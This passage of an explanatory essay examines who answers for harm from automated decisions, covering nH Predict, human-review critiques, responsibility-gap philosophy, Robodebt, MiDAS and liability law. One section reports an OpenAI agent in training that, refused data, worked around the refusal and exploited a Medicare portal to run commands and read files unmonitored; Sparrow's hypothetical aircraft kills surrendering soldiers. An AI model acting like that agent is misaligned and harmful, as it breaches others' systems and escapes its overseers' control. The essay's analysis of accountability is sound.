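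Uber deserves blame too. It had caught other drivers using phones, so it had good reason to expect that some would stop watching the road. Yet it removed the second employee, switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, and designed its own braking assuming the driver would be ready. When it resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it had put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's braking switched on, and removed the one-second pause. Although those changes show how much of the danger had been under Uber's control, the criminal case dealt only with the driver.

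### nH Predict

Vasquez neglected the job of checking a machine. In US health insurance, former employees say that their employer penalised them for departing from one.

nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with records of earlier ones. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, used it in managing care for people on Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the US government funds mainly for people over 65. Its case managers followed each patient's progress and helped determine when coverage should end.

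Citing internal documents and former employees, the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in *STAT* in November 2023 that managers had told these staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%. One former case manager said the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

Suppose a case manager has 25 patients, each with an estimated stay of 20 days. If the 1% target applies to her whole caseload of 500 days, she can add five days. A single patient with an infection could use up all five. She would still be allowed to recommend more time for other patients, but she would risk her job each time she did.

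UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that physicians make any decision to deny coverage. This could be accurate even if the reported targets were real. A physician might sign every denial while the tool's estimate largely determined which patients were considered for denial, and when. The physician would then be held responsible for the decision without anyone having to answer for the target.

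Patients' families sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, because patients who appeal against denials win about nine times in ten. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those 200 cases are weak evidence about the other 99,800, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The true error rate could therefore be far below 90%. The figures still suggest that very few denials received a second look.

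In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the insurer had followed its own terms. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. If the claims succeed, the insurer will be held responsible for breaking its promise of human decisions, a promise that otherwise helps it deflect criticism of its software.

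### Oversight as permission

Green argues that governments encourage a similar shift of blame when they allow agencies to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". If reviewers can't reliably catch errors, as Green concluded from the research, this condition lets agencies use the algorithm without protecting the public. The policy makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame a junior employee who was supposed to prevent the harm.

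Green's survey of 41 policies supports the first part of this argument by showing how often they rely on a human check. It is harder to know how many agencies would have rejected a flawed algorithm without that reassurance. Some might have bought it anyway and employed no reviewer. Green would make agencies justify the algorithm itself before they adopt it, and he does not recommend simply removing the reviewer.

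In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to companies and commentators. They compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company uses vague environmental language to make its products look better than they are. They also point out that a proposed EU AI liability law, since withdrawn, gave companies a reason to say that a person played a part in their systems, because it would have excluded such systems.

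Wilson and colleagues think the loop is a misleading metaphor. In a control loop such as a thermostat's, information leads to action. When a friend says they'll keep you "in the loop", you expect to receive information but not necessarily to do anything. A company can use the phrase in the second sense and let the public assume it means the first. The benefit agency could truthfully say that a caseworker is in the loop when all she gets is a nightly list of suspensions.

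They suggest asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the person has no evident effect on decisions, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. The warning is useful, but a small hospital might have a careful reviewer and no money to study the reviewer's effect. Its claim would be unproven, but that wouldn't make it misleading. An insurer that advertised its physicians' judgement while penalising staff for departing from an estimate would have a much weaker excuse.

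### When a reviewer can refuse

These criticisms can make reviewers sound like victims, and many professionals would object to that. A doctor who signs a denial of care has training, a licence and a duty to the patient, so if she can refuse to sign, following the software does not excuse her. Excusing her would also be unwise, because in the flight-simulation experiment that Cummings describes, people made fewer errors when they had to justify their decisions.

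The objection is sound, but it doesn't excuse the designers, because one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. The manager who set a doctor's target is fully to blame for setting it, even though the doctor can also be fully to blame for signing without reading.

But the objection holds only if the doctor can really refuse. She must be able to change the outcome without permission from whoever set the target. She also needs enough information to recognise a case she should refuse, and her employer must not punish her for refusals that turn out to be justified. Even then, she could stop only one wrong denial at a time. To be responsible for a pattern of them, she would need the authority to have the software suspended, or at least to make a manager explain why its use should continue.

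Suppose a caseworker at the benefit agency needs 12 minutes to check a flag properly, including a phone call to the employer. She can check 40 flags in an eight-hour day, so the agency needs three caseworkers for its 120 daily flags. If it employs only one, she can't take responsibility for all 120 decisions, however conscientious she is.

She can still choose what to sign. If she confirms the other 80 flags unread, she vouches for checks she hasn't made and bears some of the blame for the result, though less if she would have lost her job for refusing. If the agency lets her mark those 80 files as unchecked and then suspends the payments anyway, it will be on record that her managers made those decisions.

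## Who is morally responsible when nobody reviews the decision?

Suppose the benefit agency ends its nominal human review, dismisses the caseworkers, and installs new software that decides claims by itself and keeps learning from the results. The cleaner moves to a cheaper flat and applies again for housing support, and the software rejects her claim. Over the past month it has learned to treat a recent move combined with uneven monthly wages as a sign of fraud, a rule that no developer wrote and no manager approved. She was entitled to the money, and without it she loses the flat.

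There is no caseworker to blame this time. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame at all.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour while it works, so its makers and users cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
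3. It would therefore be unfair to blame them for what it does in that case.

If a machine cannot deserve blame either, then nobody does.

Matthias thinks that for ordinary products, the operating instructions settle who is responsible. They tell users what the product will do, which gives users control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine can't come with complete instructions, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens after the sale.

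One of his examples is a lift system that learns how people move around an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually make waiting times as short as possible overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. It could not have prevented all such errors either, because the system learns by trial and error.

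Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check each decision. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, and argues that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That doesn't always follow, since a pathologist might use the program to catch her own mistakes. But his argument does apply to the benefit agency, which installed its software to avoid paying caseworkers.

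The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is to blame for it". A factory that sells fireworks with faulty fuses can predict that some customers will lose a finger, even if it can't predict which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a machine will work in a given case. However, he concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

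### Sparrow's robot war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It knows the soldiers want to surrender and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when there is no pilot.

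Sparrow considers whether the designers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the aircraft itself could be responsible. The more autonomous the weapon, he argues, the less its designers or the officer can be responsible for what it chooses. If armies blamed the officer anyway, they would sometimes be holding him entirely responsible for actions he couldn't control. He rules out the aircraft because nobody can punish a machine. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the problem.

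Sparrow adds the premise that someone must be able to bear responsibility for deaths in war. He thinks armies owe this even to their enemies, because killing them without it treats them like vermin. He also thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he wants morality and law to adapt.

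Sparrow says that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for now, but he expects military pressure to eventually remove that person.

The aircraft in Sparrow's argument is much more independent than the drone that searches ten square kilometres for tanks. It has something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them. Sparrow says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The commander who sent the drone had a good deal of control, so Sparrow's argument does much less to excuse him. The same is true of the managers who chose to let the benefit software learn from live claims.

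### Many hands and the Therac-25

The problem of many hands is older, and it can arise with software that doesn't learn, such as the program in the Therac-25 radiation machine. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the overdoses, found that an operator who mistyped the treatment mode and corrected it quickly could leave the machine in a dangerous state. Hardware in an earlier model blocked such overdoses, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she tended to ignore them.

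With the Therac-25, the difficulty is deciding how much blame each person deserves. In Matthias's lift example, everyone may have done their job well, so an investigation may achieve less. Complete records from the Therac-25's manufacturer might show who decided to leave out the hardware interlocks, and why, but similar records for the lift might show only that competent people had built a system that was still learning.

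In 2025, Herman Veluwenkamp proposed a related distinction between epistemic and normative responsibility gaps. Roughly, a gap is epistemic when we don't know who is responsible, and normative when nobody is responsible but someone ought to be.

The cleaner's refusal involves both kinds of difficulty, because a developer, a data supplier and several managers contributed to it, and the software then changed its own rule. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in blame long before AI. In their view, AI makes the problem worse by involving more parties and making decisions harder to predict and explain.

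### Four gaps in one refusal

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that blame is only one of the things that can go missing. All four of their gaps could appear in the cleaner's case:

| Gap | What is missing | At the benefit agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody knew the software's new rule or could have predicted it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | The employee who takes the cleaner's call can't make sense of the refusal |
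| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their conduct to a public body | Legislators ask how the agency decides claims, and it refers them to a contractor that keeps its methods secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | The developer assumes the agency is checking for wrongful refusals, and the agency assumes the developer is |

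Both accountability gaps are failures of answerability. They can come from opaque algorithms, but also from software that shifts caseworkers' discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on US states where private contractors could not or would not explain the failures of welfare software.

An agency can close one gap without closing the others. If experts work out the software's rule six months later, the agency can explain the refusal to legislators, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it. Even if the agency compensates the cleaner, it still owes her an explanation.

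Active responsibility is different because failing in it can make someone blameworthy when otherwise nobody would be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an IT manager who sincerely believes that limiting her products' harmful effects isn't her job. Her sincerity doesn't excuse her if she should have known better. At the agency, the developer and the managers each relied on the other to make checks, without asking whether anyone was making them. They neglected what Moor called a continuing responsibility, and each deserves some blame for that.

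### Can people be to blame for choosing the machine?

Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap often point to the decision to use the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a commander could be culpable if he deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable and it unlawfully kills civilians. They reach the same conclusion about a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

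Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises a more general argument by Daniel Tigard. He argues that if we can trace responsibility for the harm to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about gaps to explain when these gaps occur and why they would be bad. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon (2025) argue that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology.

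Suppose tests show that the agency's software will wrongly refuse about 100 of every 10,000 claimants. The manager then knows roughly how many people will be wrongly refused, though not that the cleaner will be one of them. If caseworkers would wrongly refuse 300, and she also provides a quick appeal, she has taken a reasonable risk, and it would be unfair to blame her for the cleaner's refusal. If she had instead skipped the tests to save time, she would deserve blame for putting people's rent at risk without checking how often the software was wrong.

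The people who deploy a system are therefore responsible for harm if they were careless or reckless, but not if the harm follows from a reasonable risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think we should accept some harm of this second kind. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we don't insist on finding someone to blame. They would accept a technology if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

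Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet established which precautions are reasonable for learning systems, the way engineers have for bridges. They also don't want engineers to settle the question alone. Courts have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence, partly because a profession may protect its own interests.

People who can legitimately escape blame may have less incentive to prevent harm, depending on how they can escape it. A manager who can escape blame only by testing the software and providing appeals has a strong incentive to do both.

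Part of Sparrow's problem remains. An officer who sends out a weapon he knows to be unpredictable is reckless, but he hasn't ordered anyone to kill prisoners. He may deserve much less blame than a pilot who chose to kill them, and the victims' families could reasonably feel that nobody has answered for the choice to kill.

### Responsibility that comes with a position

Another answer is to assign responsibility to whoever holds a certain position, whether or not they did anything wrong. If a dog bites someone, its owner should apologise, help the victim and keep the dog on a lead, even if it had never bitten anyone before. Some philosophers use trained animals as a model for autonomous machines. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for what these weapons do.

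The agency's director could have this kind of responsibility for every refusal. She would owe the cleaner an explanation and a correction, and she would have to find out who else the software had wrongly refused. She would have these duties even if she could not have predicted the error. The cleaner then wouldn't have to work out which of a dozen people made a mistake before anyone helped her.

This closes much of the gap in answerability, but not the gap in blame. If the agency treated the director's position as proof of her guilt, it would turn her into a moral crumple zone. The arrangement also works only if she has real power. If she can't inspect the contractor's software or suspend its use, she can apologise to the cleaner but can't stop the same thing from happening again. Whether anyone must also pay compensation is a legal question.

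### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out conditions that designers should meet before any harm occurs. They take "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and argue that having a human in the loop isn't enough to achieve such control.

In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements into two conditions for automated systems, which they call tracking and tracing.

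**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed to do this. It was detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It gave good results on those pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

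The benefit software fails in the same way. Suppose two claimants have both recently moved and have uneven monthly wages. One is the cleaner, whose wages are uneven only because some months contain two paydays. The other is hiding a second job. The agency has a reason to refuse only the second, but the software refuses both. It might still have a low error rate if few honest claimants fit the pattern, so a low error rate doesn't prove that a system tracks the right reasons.

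**Tracing** means that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can and cannot do, and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as a driver who is too drunk to control her car when she crashes. She is responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive.

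Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to systems involving many people. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that can steer them out of danger, and pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. Responsibility for a collision may trace back to the pilot's failure to check, if he could have done so, or to the designers, if they misunderstood their own system in a way he couldn't have discovered.

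At the agency, the developer may understand the software but regard claimants as someone else's concern, while the director feels responsible for claimants but doesn't know that the software rewrites its rules. Tracing fails because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Training the director or giving the developer a duty to claimants could fix this without bringing back any caseworkers.

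A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when nobody reviews its decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a driverless car in its own lane, with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that systems which reprogram themselves will always meet the conditions for such control.

The theory doesn't specify *whose* reasons a system should track. A minister who wants to cut spending has a reason to refuse doubtful claims, and the software may track that reason very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The theory also doesn't specify who deserves blame if an agency uses a system that fails its conditions. The natural answer is whoever decided to use the system when they could have found out that it didn't meet those conditions.

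### Could the machine itself be accountable?

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that some artificial agents can be morally accountable without minds. On their view, an agent that interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and adapts can be a source of good or evil, and people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders distinguish this accountability from responsibility, which requires mental states such as intentions.

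Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They matter morally because they carry the intentions of the people who design and use them, and treating them as independent agents hides the role of those people.

Floridi and Sanders can reply that calling software accountable doesn't make anyone less responsible, which is true in principle. But if the agency retrains its software and announces that it has held the system to account, the announcement makes it sound as if the inquiry is over, even though the cleaner has learned nothing about why managers let the software change its rules without supervision. Calling the retraining a repair would be just as accurate, and would invite people to ask who let the fault arise.

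### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher defends some responsibility gaps because they can spare people from what he calls tragic choices. In such a choice, moral obligations conflict, and the one a person doesn't fulfil still weighs on them. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other.

People can deny the conflict, make the choice and live with it, or hand the choice over. Handing it to another person just moves the burden to them. Danaher gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. He assumes that a machine suffers no such distress. But handing the choice to a machine fully relieves people only if they accept that neither they nor the machine is responsible for it.

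He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice really is tragic. This is partly meant to stop people from hiding their own part in an outcome behind a machine, which other writers call agency laundering. If a justified delegation still caused serious harm, a public insurance fund could compensate the victims without finding anyone liable.

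None of this would excuse the agency for refusing the cleaner's claim. She met its rules, so it had no conflicting obligations to resolve and simply made a mistake.

A better case for Danaher would be an agency with 100 flats and 300 equally desperate families. By Kuflik's test, officials who let software choose among the families would not be abdicating if they kept checking that it did what they had authorised and could withdraw its authority. But Danaher also thinks an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because it hides the trade-offs. If the officials can't tell from the system or its results how it ranks the families, they can't make that check, and they would be abdicating if they relied on the system.

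The relief would also go mainly to the officials, since 200 families would still have nowhere to live. If the problem is that people unfairly blame officials for impossible choices, people could stop blaming them and still expect an explanation. Danaher has some grounds to doubt that they would, since people are quick to blame others. But even if software spares officials from choosing between families, someone should still have to explain why there are only 100 flats.

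## Who answered for the harm after human review was removed?

Governments have let software make decisions like the one about the cleaner's claim, and courts and inquiries have examined some of the results. Two of the best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system, which both wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. In a third case, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026 while nobody was supervising its individual actions.

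In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied how Dutch agencies handled student grants and traffic fines. Front-line officials had once used discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular person. Bovens and Zouridis argued that automation moved this discretion to the people who design the system, such as the lawyers and programmers who turn a statute into code. A careless designer can harm everyone the rule covers, rather than one claimant at a time, without meeting any of them.

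### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. The department had long checked recipients' reported income against tax records. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer looked into the case and could ask the employer for payroll records before deciding whether the recipient owed anything.

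From 2016 the software instead sent recipients a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't show when they had earned the money, the software divided their income evenly across the fortnights of the year and calculated a debt from the average. By the end of 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously handled in a year.

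Averaging gave wrong results because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A man earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. His annual income is A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight.

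| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$800 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Correct benefit for 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |

He received A$6,500, the amount he was entitled to, but the software would calculate that he owed A$4,550. The average is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits move in and out of casual work.

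In effect, the department had made him the reviewer of its software. The debt would stand if he did nothing, and to clear himself he would have to find payslips that might be several years old, perhaps from a business that had since closed. Unlike the department, he had no legal power to demand records from employers.

### Who answered for Robodebt

Recipients began complaining publicly in late 2016. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised how the department was treating them. The same year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient.

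Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in parliament in June 2020 for any hurt or harm. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after new evidence emerged about what officials knew.

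Much of that evidence came from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel testimony. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. She had heard from two mothers whose sons took their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. She also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal still reached Cabinet without a warning that the law would have to change.

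Holmes referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate, on the grounds that she had already fully explored their conduct. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, a retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, then reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest.

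The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026, nearly 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both deceived people whose work could have exposed the problem with the whole scheme, which compliance officers could not have stopped by checking individual debts.

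The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It concluded there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because prosecutors could not use key admissions from its investigation. Compelling people to answer questions can help an inquiry establish what happened, but can also make them harder to convict.

Morrison, the minister responsible for the proposal in 2015, was among the four people the commission cleared of corruption. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the commission attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. He blamed the departments' officials and said ministers had to be able to rely on their advice. That is a fair defence against a charge of corruption but a weaker answer to the people who received false debts, because someone still had to ask how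 a large saving could come from records the government had held for years.

Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Agencies could reprimand, fine or demote those who still worked for them, but not those who had left.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

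Until October 2013, staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. That month the agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which could compare a claim with employers' records, question the claimant and issue a finding of fraud without any employee taking part. Around the same time, the agency cut roughly a third of its staff.

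MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt. It sometimes took a worker's earnings for a three-month quarter and spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she truthfully claimed to be out of work.

MiDAS accused people of fraud, which requires intent, rather than just of being overpaid. It sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty by default. They then had to repay the money with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a disputed $1,000 could become a demand for more than $5,000. The state could also take money from their wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when the money was taken.

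The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. That rate applies only to these findings, not to all the claims that MiDAS processed. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

A wider review covered fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. According to Robert Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, about 85% of the 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which a person had taken some part, for a total of roughly 44,000 wrong findings. The error rate may have been lower when a person took part because people caught some errors, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.

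Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and that August the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human review. In 2017 the state moved the agency's director to another post. By then the state was refunding about $21 million to people it had wrongly accused.

Other claimants sought compensation beyond their refunds for what they had lost while the state held their money. The state argued that they had sued too late, and later that the Michigan constitution gave them no right to damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants, four to three, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

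### The agent on the Medicare portal

In the third case, OpenAI was running an unreleased model as an agent during internal training and evaluation, and the case did not start with an agency dismissing its reviewers. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. When it was refused data, it found a way around the refusal, whereas a human researcher could have asked for permission or given up.

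Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password, and used this to read internal program files and settings and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

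The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company apparently had nobody monitoring it closely enough to intervene. OpenAI identified the break-in by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, while searching the records of billions of past runs. It had begun that search after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By then, OpenAI could use the records to work out what the agent had done but not to stop it. The company has since added monitoring that lets staff halt training as soon as a model uses the internet in an unintended way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

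OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators would examine why the government's systems had also failed to detect the break-in. The portal was old, and the minister in charge asked staff to move its data to a better-protected system. Services Australia was therefore responsible for a weakness in the website, though this doesn't excuse OpenAI for letting an agent exploit it.

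On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI may well not have instructed the agent to do this, but it decided to give the agent internet access and to run it without closer monitoring. Kwon said the new monitoring had allowed the company to report a separate intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

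In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies, including those that fail to report incidents quickly. The recommendations included a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* also reports that the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. The government expects to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and new offences don't usually apply to earlier conduct. By the end of November, OpenAI had apologised and changed its monitoring, but no authority had announced a penalty.

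### Did responsibility disappear?

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person had done | Checked mismatches and could ask employers for records | Decided whether a claimant had committed fraud | Nobody had reviewed this agent's steps before |
| What replaced it | Averaged income and letters to recipients | Questionnaires and automatic fraud findings | An agent acting by itself, with records to check later |
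| How the harm came to light | Complaints, tribunal rulings and court cases | Complaints, court cases and the agency's review | The developer's search of old records |
| Who answered | The government apologised and paid; some officials faced penalties | The state paid; the agency's director changed jobs | OpenAI apologised |

Robodebt and MiDAS are poor examples of a responsibility gap. Neither system needed to learn anything to cause the harm. People had chosen the rule that spread income evenly and could have predicted its effect on irregular earners. The Medicare case is closer to a gap because nobody seems to have told the agent to break in, although OpenAI chose the conditions that allowed it to.

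Responsibility moved much as Bovens and Zouridis would have expected. Under Robodebt, the discretion a compliance officer once had over a single debt became a choice about how to calculate hundreds of thousands of them. But the most serious findings concerned senior officials who had misled others about the scheme, not the people who programmed it. Investigators who look only at the code can miss the people who got the scheme approved and kept it running.

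Enforcement against the institutions was slow. Michigan settled nine years after it introduced MiDAS, and Australia was still agreeing to pay Robodebt compensation about ten years after that scheme began. Both paid with public money, so taxpayers bore the cost of particular officials' decisions. Enforcement against individuals was probably worse than slow, because some had left the public service before anyone could discipline them, and the commission found two officials corrupt but did not refer them to prosecutors. None of these obstacles arose from the difficulty of understanding a complicated machine.

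These cases can't show how often automation fails, because agencies whose software works well are rarely the subject of a public inquiry. The same selection can make accountability look better than it is. The people harmed by Robodebt and MiDAS had lawyers, journalists and eventually courts on their side, and OpenAI had kept its records. Where nobody complains or keeps records, a similar failure may never become public, and then no one will have to answer for it.

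## Who is legally liable when no person was supervising?

Most people harmed by an automated system will never get a public inquiry, but they can sue for compensation without showing that anyone deserves moral blame. The proof they need depends on the kind of claim, and some kinds are much harder to use when no individual made the harmful decision.

### Three ways to claim

Suppose a delivery company's van turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist has a fairly simple claim if a careless employee was driving, but if the van was driving itself, she has three main options.

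**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. The cyclist must prove that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. She might prove that a driver didn't check his mirror, but if there was no driver, she has to find an earlier careless choice, such as releasing the software without testing it near cycle lanes. The evidence of that choice is probably in the developer's files.

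**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. In its strict form, the cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the van was defective and that the defect caused her injury. One crash isn't enough to prove a defect, since even a well-designed van might occasionally hit someone. She may have to pay an expert to examine the software.

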